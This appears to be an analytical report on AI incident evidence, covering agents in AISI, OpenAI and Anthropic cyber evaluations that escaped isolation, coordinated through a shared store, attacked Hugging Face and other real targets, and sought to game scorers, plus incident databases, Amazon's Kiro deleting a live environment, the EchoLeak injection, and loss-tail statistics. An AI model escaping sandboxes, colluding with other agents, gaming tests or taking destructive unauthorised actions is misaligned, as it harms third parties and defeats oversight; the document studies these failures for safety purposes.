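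Willison wrote afterward that it was "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had published similar evidence on July 21, four days before its own incident began. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described an earlier test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. Like Knight after its 2011 loss, AISI then strengthened the part that had been in danger, but an agent with an unsolvable task could still reach everyone else on the internet.

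The same study measured how often models broke the rules of a test. Every model did so at times, with rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI therefore knew that breaking the rules was common, and it had seen one model do so on the open internet. It had not anticipated a failure as severe as an agent spending days deceiving real people.

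### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was larger and did real damage. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal store. On July 8 they began exchanging messages through the store, and they also used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

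In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

None of the three conditions was rare in that test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators had already suggested that some might be impossible. OpenAI had deliberately given some agents far more reasoning time than its customers get. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the store since May.

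The three conditions occurred together because each led to the next. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could not finish their task looked for a way to cheat, which led them to the store and then to the other agents. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. An assessor who multiplied the three probabilities as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

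The number of agents also increased the risk. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. A single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86%.

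The growth of the board resembles a cascade with m above 1, in which each agent brings in more than one other on average. But m can't be estimated from this growth, because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and some of those would have found the board without another agent bringing them in.

The agents' apparent mistake about the automated scorer does support the idea of an unlucky coincidence. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They didn't simply submit the answers, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. If so, agents that understood the scorer correctly could have cheated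 successfully on the first night and would have had much less reason to attack anyone. An assessor would have been unlikely to predict this. OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were looking for solutions to steal.

### What OpenAI knew before July 8

OpenAI's own chronology supports another reading, that the company had repeated warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

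The agents carried on, and late on July 4 their activity overwhelmed the store. On July 5, investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, after another internal alert, and disclosed their involvement the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the episode as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded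 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hindsight probably makes the June 27 alert look clearer than it was. Agents in a hacking test produce suspicious traffic all the time, and nobody has published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the evidence was clear on July 5, when OpenAI found that its agents' test had ended with an intruder in control of a shared system and could see that its isolation had failed.

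After the July 7 restart, thousands of persistent agents with unsolvable tasks still shared a service connected to the outside world. The best defence of the restart is that OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and the agents then found a different one, but the repair dealt with only one route and left the larger problem in place. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board's existence or significance, although other staff had known of it for weeks. This closely fits Turner's idea of an incubation period before a disaster.

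The earlier episodes also made the later one more likely. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available. Some training tasks unintentionally rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and this kind of probing increased as training went on. Precursors usually give warning of a risk without changing it, but here the model may have learned from them.

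The repeated-warning explanation is therefore stronger than chance. Chance may explain why the agents chose Hugging Face and which flaw they found, but it doesn't explain why a test that had already got out of control was running again two days after the discovery. The evidence is fairly reliable because OpenAI itself supplied the dates that reflect badly on it. The outside investigators can't confirm most of those dates, because they concentrated on July 7 to 13 and their remit didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

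### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. It reported a similar reduction for Codex, its coding product, compared with the lighter, generic instructions that researchers normally use in tests.

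This is good evidence that the surrounding conditions can matter as much as the model. It is weaker evidence that the incident was a fluke, because OpenAI chose the research conditions and used them routinely. If every test uses a set-up that raises the rate of an attack a hundredfold, the higher rate is the normal rate for those tests.

OpenAI called the Codex result preliminary, and the words "can drop" suggest a best case. The absolute risk also depends on the starting rate. If 5% of runs go wrong under research conditions, a hundredfold reduction leaves 1 in 2,000, so a company that launches 20,000 agents should still expect ten to misbehave. Where agents recruit one another into a group, the benefit could be much larger than a hundredfold, because a few scattered agents might never find each other. It could be smaller where one agent can do serious harm alone, as in AISI's case.

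Outsiders can't yet tell which part of the production set-up accounts for the difference. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt may have lacked a sentence about what was off limits, and that omission could explain much of the difference or very little of it.

### Anthropic's search of its records

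OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, across three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

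All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers. According to its prompts, the model had no internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The most damaging incident happened because Irregular had given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and attacked it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular normally checks that invented names are not in use, but this website was obscure and the check missed it. The name clash is as clear a marginal condition as the server that Knight's technician missed. It did no harm in most runs, because most agents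 found the simulated target where the instructions said it would be.

The other two incidents did not depend on that coincidence. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the other, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. Closing the open connection would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on that single layer of defence. A company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

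Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they saw was simulated. It later withdrew that judgement and concluded in a fuller assessment (Anthropic, 2026) that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. The research model had stopped once it realised that its target was real, and the July post treated this as encouraging. But the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same log, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

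### How rare were these failures?

Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI counted ten in 122, or about 1 in 12, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. Part of the gap exists because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in conditions.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
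| Runs | 122 | Tens of thousands | 141,006 |
| Runs affected | 10 | About 700 in the attack | 6 |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Restricted, but agents found a flaw | Open by mistake |
| Obstacle to the intended solution | Hard task, sometimes with a faulty prompt | Many tasks that no model had solved | Some targets that agents could not reach |
| How the testers found out | Security alert | Security alert, after the victim's announcement | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

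Anthropic later simulated such a situation with a misconfigured task that could only be solved by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the task was a simulation. But they suggest that the 1 in 23,500 figure mainly reflects how rarely tests put a model in that situation, and much less how the model would behave once there. If testers created such situations more often, even by accident, the failures would probably become more common too.

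The number of announcements doesn't reliably show how many separate failures occurred. In early August OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had also reached real systems from Irregular's tests. A spokesperson for Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, although Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different one. Whether Irregular's issue lay in one scenario or several, the announcements cover only three separate set-ups, at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in two of these set-ups.

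After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable, particularly because the first disclosure had prompted the second. The incidents themselves were spread over a longer period. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had occurred in January, in logs that its first search had missed.

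Incidents in three set-ups are still too many to be a rare coincidence. If five organisations ran tests like these, and each had an independent 5% chance of such an incident during the first seven months of 2026, the chance of three or more having one would be about 1 in 860. Either the chance for each organisation was well above 5%, or several of them shared the same conditions. The second explanation fits the evidence well. The testers all switched off the usual filters and gave persistent models hard or impossible tasks, and none had monitoring that stopped the agents in time. These choices were ordinary in the field, and AISI described its own configuration as common practice.

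In a wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million logs, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The scan still suggests that the danger was concentrated in one kind of test, which testers can identify and restrict beforehand.

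Anthropic knew of no such incidents before it began its search on July 23, although at least two had already happened. A risk estimate based on its record at that time would have started from a count of zero.

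## What incident databases can and cannot show

Anthropic's count of incidents rose from zero to four only because people searched its logs. Public databases have a similar weakness because they include only events that someone has noticed and publicly reported. They are still the largest body of evidence on how AI systems fail, and several research teams have used them to study causes.

### How the collections are built

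The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project launched in 2020, collects press reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before adding it. Reports about the same event are grouped into one incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent only one report, but a few, mostly current or former editors, had each sent hundreds.

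*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on June 17, 2026, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives a figure of 1,600. The database's rate of growth is a poor measure of how often AI fails. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, some of them for old events. One cluster came from reporting in Kosovo that the editors had collected as a group.

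AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is larger, with 2,249 records on the same day in June. It includes controversies, so an entry need not involve a malfunction. The OECD's monitor groups news articles into events and covers hazards as well as incidents.

It is unclear how far AIID and AIAAIC overlap. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title and found only six in both. But May, Krüger and Leich merged these two databases with two smaller ones in January 2024 and wrote in *SoK* that AIAAIC already listed most of what the others contained. They removed about a third of their relevant entries as duplicates, whereas Wang and colleagues removed 3% of theirs. The two teams selected different incidents, which may explain the difference in duplicate rates. If it doesn't, Wang and colleagues' newer study counts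 some events twice.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and has none of its own. A language model reads the reports and assigns each incident a cause, a type of risk and a severity. According to MIT, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 reports, so most of the seven risk categories had one test case each. AIID described the tool as a proof of concept.

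The model's rough labels class about half of the incidents as intentional, and about half involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Voice-cloning scams do real harm, but such cases are of little use for studying accidents. They also distort trends. MIT found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If such failures stayed at 100 a year while deepfake incidents rose from 50 to 200, the failures' share would fall from 67% to 33% without any system becoming more reliable.

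### One entry may cover one failure or hundreds

The number of incidents in a database depends partly on how it counts repeated failures. A coding agent made by Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and AIAAIC covers them in one entry. Waymo's violations at school buses could likewise be counted as one incident or more than twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures as an open question.

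The choice matters for the coincidence claim, because recurrence is some of the best evidence that a system has a standing fault. Merging repeated incidents makes a recurring fault look like a single piece of bad luck, while listing them separately can make it look like many unrelated accidents. May and colleagues acknowledged that they might have deleted incidents that seemed identical but differed slightly, for example in automated driving. A slight difference between two crashes may be the marginal condition an investigator is looking for.

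### What the studies of causes found

As in the Uber and Waymo cases, distinguishing a coincidence from a recurring fault requires data on ordinary operation and on repeat incidents. Four studies have coded incidents by cause or something close to it, in increasing detail.

May and colleagues used the broadest labels. From about 2,400 entries they selected 240 incidents between 2014 and 2023 that threatened safety, security or both. The first author classified each as misbehaviour by the system or misuse by a person. Of the 132 that threatened safety alone, 123 were misbehaviour, and 91 of the 132 had serious consequences. Tesla's driver-assistance systems accounted for 50 of them. The label would be the same whether those 50 were one recurring fault or 50 different combinations of road, light and driver.

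*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a Georgetown University study, distinguishes six ways in which harm occurs. Three are intentional: designing a system to do harm, misusing one, and attacking one. The unintentional ones are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. Hoffmann developed the list from more than 200 incidents and then applied it to a random sample of 200 from AIID. AI failure played a part in 89 of the sampled incidents. In 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

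Hoffmann allowed an incident to have several mechanisms, so her method can identify failures that occurred together. But they need not have occurred together by chance. One of her cases concerns an English test that immigrants to Britain took to qualify for visas. The testing company used voice-recognition software to find people who had sat the test for someone else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. The software and the reviewers both failed routinely during those three years.

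Wang and colleagues coded what the people around an agent could see, stop or undo. They searched AIID and AIAAIC for incidents that involved agents, checked 950 candidates against the news reports and kept 695. From these they derived 12 types of failure, such as an agent going beyond its task (261 incidents) or an error that nobody noticed before it affected something else (152). Two authors independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. When the team checked 280 entries that their search had left out, 23 belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted the existing types. This sample suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

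Every type of incident occurred both when a person was involved at each step and when the agent worked alone. But the agent was working alone in 54 of the 60 incidents where people saw the problem and had no real chance to stop it, as Perrow's idea of tight coupling would predict. Wang and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about frequency, because they could study only incidents that had been publicized.

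The study's types describe weak points, such as a missing approval step. Most of these persist over time, so coding them doesn't show what was different on the day of the harm. The study also repeats errors from press reports. It uses the PocketOS backups, "deleted alongside the database", as an example of how an action can destroy the means of reversing it, but Railway had recovered the data within days.

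*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 failures in products that combine several AI components, none of them drawn from press reports. Of these, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies, and each had a documented analysis of its root cause. Two researchers recorded where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. They found that 34% of the failures grew as they passed from one component to the next. In 51%, the product kept giving wrong answers while every health check passed. Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

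One company's product answered questions by searching its documents. It converted each document and each question into a list of numbers and looked for the closest match. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new conversion model but left the questions on the old one, so the two sets of numbers could no longer be compared. The search still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the product wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. One careless change had caused the failure, and neither part had broken, as in Leveson's example of the Mars lander.

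Paul and Nandy also built a test system of six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault, one at a time, running each 100 times. Without protection, a fault reached 3.8 components on average, so a failure in that system could spread widely without several faults coinciding. With "circuit breakers", which cut off a failing component and substitute a standard reply, a fault reached 0.4 components on average.

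Paul and Nandy's study is the most informative of the four on how failures spread, but it can't show how often coincidences matter. They classified each failure by where it began, so one that needed two simultaneous faults would still have a single origin in their data. They also never injected two faults at once. Their sample is not limited to severe failures, since any failure that led to a call to the engineer on duty qualified.

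### What the records leave out

News reports rarely include the context that a causal analysis needs. Since 2023, AIID's editors have recorded public responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents. They contrast this with a study of the Tempe crash that identified 24 sources of risk and could draw on official investigations, which most incidents never get.

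Different accidents look alike without context. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two accidents that involved the same driverless vehicle and caused similar harm. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign, but a database could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

Near misses are mostly absent from incident databases. AIID's definition includes events that nearly caused harm, but reporters seldom hear of an error that an engineer caught in time. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses with AI, although other dangerous industries have them. Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

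The databases also don't measure exposure, which is their most serious gap. Suppose an access token with excessive permissions was present in 80% of the incidents in which an agent deleted a database. If 80% of all projects that use agents have such a token, projects with the token are no more likely to have such an incident than projects without one. If only 5% do, they are 76 times as likely. More incident reports can't settle which is true, because they don't cover the projects that had no incident.

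### A causal framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators look for three kinds of cause. *System factors* are choices made in building the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to the incident, such as an ambiguous request, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden commands. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

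The framework links each kind of cause to the evidence that could confirm it. Investigators would need complete activity logs, the system's exact version and settings, its change history, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. With these they could also reconstruct and rerun the incident.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, allowed an e-mail with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could suggest a factor of each kind, but they could not tell from public facts whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied. Even the model's written reasoning, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", might not show which had happened.

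The framework can also cover incidents caused by a combination of conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have tipped the model towards flattery. If so, the incident required several conditions at once, but they did not coincide by chance. OpenAI had put all the changes into one release, so testing them together could have revealed the problem.

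The most useful proposal for testing the coincidence claim may be that of Ezell and colleagues, who want developers to keep full logs of all activity for a default period. The logs would include uneventful sessions, which investigators could compare with the harmful one. They would have to start quickly, because in 2025 Anthropic normally deleted such records after 30 days and had agreements with some business customers to store nothing.

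### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, with fields designed for agent incidents. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Editors must fill in what the agent did, how independently it acted, how the event began and which safeguards were in place, or mark the field as unknown.

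The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. Only 184 of its records (38%) involve actual harm. Almost all of those come from attacks in real use or from failures without an attacker, and five come from the 285 records that began as researchers' disclosures or demonstrations.

Mixing these sources can create a false pattern. Among records in which a generative system itself took the action, 8% of those about simple assistants involved harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% and 45%. This suggests that the original contrast is poor evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but it doesn't show that autonomy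 is harmless, because some groups in the calculation contain only one or two records.

The most useful part for studying accidents is a group of 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did harm. Security tests can miss such failures entirely. For example, all 1,054 test cases for agents in InjecAgent involve an attacker.

The registry's "unknown" labels are valuable because they show how little the sources contain. Of its 487 records, 390 have no information on how safeguards performed, and none specifies the agent's access to tools. The registry has no exposure data either. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The team's employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in which dangers the registry emphasises. As it stands, the registry can help researchers choose cases to investigate, but it can't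 show how often coincidences cause incidents.

### Testing one incident for coincidence

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

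Under the framework, the permissions were a contextual factor. The deletion looks like an error of decision, but if Kiro did not realise that the environment was live, it was an error of understanding. Any training or instructions that made deletion seem an acceptable way to fix a bug would be a system factor. All of this helps explain the outage, but deciding whether it was a coincidence takes more information.

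| Field | In the account by Wang and colleagues | Needed to test for a coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A bug fix | Exact instructions, and how similar tasks ended |
| Permissions | An engineer's elevated access | Share of Kiro's tasks that had such access |
| Safeguard | Two-person approval, bypassed | How often other changes bypassed it |
| Agent's choice | Delete and recreate the environment | How often Kiro chooses this in ordinary work and in reruns |
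| Earlier events | At least one other disruption within months | Its cause, and any deletions that someone stopped in time |
| Exposure | No figure | Number of tasks Kiro carried out |

Suppose that Kiro handles 100 such tasks a day, that one in 10 carries elevated access, and that the agent chooses deletion in one task in 1,000. If elevated access and deletion are independent, they coincide and cause an outage about once every 100 days. Outages would be just as frequent if every task carried elevated access and the agent chose deletion in one task in 10,000. Only the first case requires two uncommon conditions to coincide, because elevated access is a permanent weakness in the second. A database would have identical entries for both cases, because it contains only the tasks in which access and deletion occurred together.

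With logs of ordinary tasks, researchers could tell the two explanations apart, and they might find a third. Engineers may grant elevated access mainly for difficult bugs, and an agent may be most likely to try something drastic on those same bugs. The difficulty of the bug would then contribute to both the elevated access and the drastic action.

Amazon could also rerun the task with ordinary permissions, with the approval rule enforced, and with clearer instructions, changing one thing at a time. It would need many runs of each version, because a model can act differently each time. Amazon might get an answer faster by examining the earlier disruption. If inherited permissions caused that one too, the December outage was the second from the same weakness within months.

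## How the severity of incidents is distributed

Incident databases are of limited use for testing the claim that a few incidents account for most of the harm, because they mostly list events without measuring their size. To test it, researchers need to know the loss from each incident, in dollars, deaths or some other unit, and have enough incidents to see how quickly large losses become rare. They have done this for nuclear accidents and data thefts, but the evidence for AI is much thinner.

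### What the exponent means

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, or power law. For losses above a minimum size m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where X is the loss from one incident and α is the tail exponent. (This m is unrelated to the m used for cascades.) Suppose m is $1 million. If α is 1.2, about 6% of incidents cost more than $10 million and 0.4% cost more than $100 million. If α is 3, the figures are 0.1% and one in a million.

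When α is above 1, the worst fraction p of incidents causes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. The worst 1% therefore cause about 46% of the harm when α is 1.2, but only about 5% when α is 3. A company can learn how much harm its failures cause from the common ones when α is 3, but when α is 1.2, a record that happens to lack the worst 1% of incidents leaves out nearly half the harm.

When the exponent α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average loss. Real losses are finite, but their average keeps rising as the record grows, because eventually a new incident outweighs many earlier ones. The largest event in such a record accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total loss, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). If α is 0.7, that share is about 30%.

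### Estimating a tail

An analyst first picks a threshold m and discards the smaller losses. The standard method, maximum likelihood, then gives

α ≈ n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

for n losses, with a standard error of about α/√n. Take five losses that are 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100 times the threshold. The estimate is 0.49, with a standard error of 0.22. Without the largest loss it would be 0.70, so a handful of incidents can't settle the matter.

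Reporting also affects the estimate because people often don't report small losses. Large losses then make up too much of the record, and the tail looks heavier than it is. If α is really 1.2 but 90% of the losses below ten times the threshold go unreported, the estimate comes out at about 0.6. Raising the threshold tenfold would correct it, but only 63 of every 1,000 incidents are that large. Analysts usually try a series of thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate stays steady.

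It is harder to show that the tail follows a power law at all. If 1,000 losses came from a log-normal distribution in which each standard deviation multiplies the loss by about 20, an analyst who fitted a power law to the largest 159 would get an exponent of about 0.63. The table compares the number of losses expected above each size under the two distributions.

| Size, relative to the threshold | Log-normal | Power law |
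|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 159 |
| 20 times | 23 | 24 |
| 400 times | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 8,000 times | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The two distributions make almost identical predictions up to 20 times the threshold. At 400 times, they differ by about two losses, which could easily be due to chance. At 8,000 times, the power law makes a loss about 16 times as likely as the other distribution does, but a record of this length probably contains no loss that large under either. The choice of distribution therefore matters most for the largest losses, where there are few or no data to test it.

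### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 that each killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They converted all the harm to 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the exponent was about 0.55. It stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as they raised the threshold from $20 million to $1 billion. It fell when the threshold was below $20 million, as it would if small accidents were missing from the data.

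The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the record. Removing it would raise the estimated exponent only to about 0.59, so the estimate doesn't depend much on that one event. But Fukushima's share of the damage is larger than the 45% expected with an exponent of 0.55. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a 60% share would correspond to an exponent of 0.4.

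One possible explanation is that the worst accidents follow a pattern of their own. Didier Sornette calls such events "dragon kings". The four largest releases of radiation cluster well above the power law that fits the smaller ones, and Wheatley and colleagues found this statistically significant (p = 0.04), though they had only 15 releases. The evidence for dragon kings in financial damage was weaker, with p-values around 0.1, and they kept the power law there. If dragon kings are real, even a heavy-tailed power law underestimates the worst accidents.

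After 1980, the median loss among accidents costing more than $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the distribution became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety measures after Three Mile Island prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think the industry began to report more small accidents. Better reporting could explain the lower median but not the heavier tail, because it would have made the tail look thinner.

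Some nuclear experts argue that past accidents aren't a sample of future ones, because each reactor is different and the industry fixes the problems each accident reveals. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns among customers even though those customers also learn from their losses. Their data support this reply, since the distribution of damage was very similar for accidents in the 1980s and accidents since 1990. The objection would be more serious for AI, because companies replace their AI systems within months.

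### Stolen records

Data breaches are a closer comparison for AI, since they also involve software and large companies. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of personal records lost. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. A formula with an extra parameter fitted no better. Below 70,000, there were fewer breaches than the power law predicts, which Maillart and Sornette attributed to small thefts that nobody reported.

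A later study, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015), found an even heavier tail in 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to April 2015. It estimated that the exponent had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37 over those years. It also found signs of a maximum breach size, which was about 200 million records at the time and growing. Breaches above 50,000 records were less than a tenth of all breaches but contained over 99% of the stolen records. However, almost 40% of the breaches had no known size, and the estimates could be wrong if many of those were large.

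Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed about the shape and the trend. They tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches of all sizes, and only the log-normal was consistent with the data. They considered Maillart and Sornette's power law indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years, and showed that a heavy tail alone can produce alarming year-to-year jumps. In their simulations, the total number of stolen records rose by 282% or more in about one year out of six.

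The studies disagree less than they seem to about how breach sizes are distributed. Maillart and Sornette claimed a power law only above 70,000 records, so its failure to fit the whole range doesn't contradict their claim. Edwards and colleagues admit that the log-normal fits imperfectly above a million records, where most of the harm lies. Still, both distributions put most of the stolen records in a few breaches. The studies do disagree about the trend, though this may be partly because Wheatley and colleagues included other countries.

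### How wrong a language model's answers are

The most detailed statistics on severity in AI concern wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 language models with downloadable weights. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. Giving the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and confidently inventing a statute or a court case scores 4. Wang then measured how quickly errors become rarer as the score rises, using a slope from earthquake research called b. A low b should mean that a model's errors are more often severe.

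Out of 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. With scores that Wang describes as a human consensus, the number rose to 85. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong about 59% of the time, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12 respectively, so DeepSeek should make far more severe errors.

DeepSeek and Ministral make errors with a score of 3 or more at almost the same rate, although their slopes differ. Wang counts 4,261 such errors per million questions for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. The slopes differ because Wang's method sets a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers errors with a score of 0.5 or more, while Ministral's covers only those with a score of 2.5 or more. When Wang also started Ministral at 0.5, in a check on a smaller set of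 questions, its slope was 0.53, which would make its tail heavier than DeepSeek's.

Direct counts of severe errors are better evidence for the general finding. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B both erred on about 60% of questions, but Llama's rate of errors scoring 3 or more was three times as high. That comparison rests on about 39 answers against 13. A human audit also found that the judges were too strict, since a third of the answers they scored 2 were right or nearly right. Even so, 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy differed significantly in their rates of severe errors. The finding is probably correct, although the slope is poor evidence for it.

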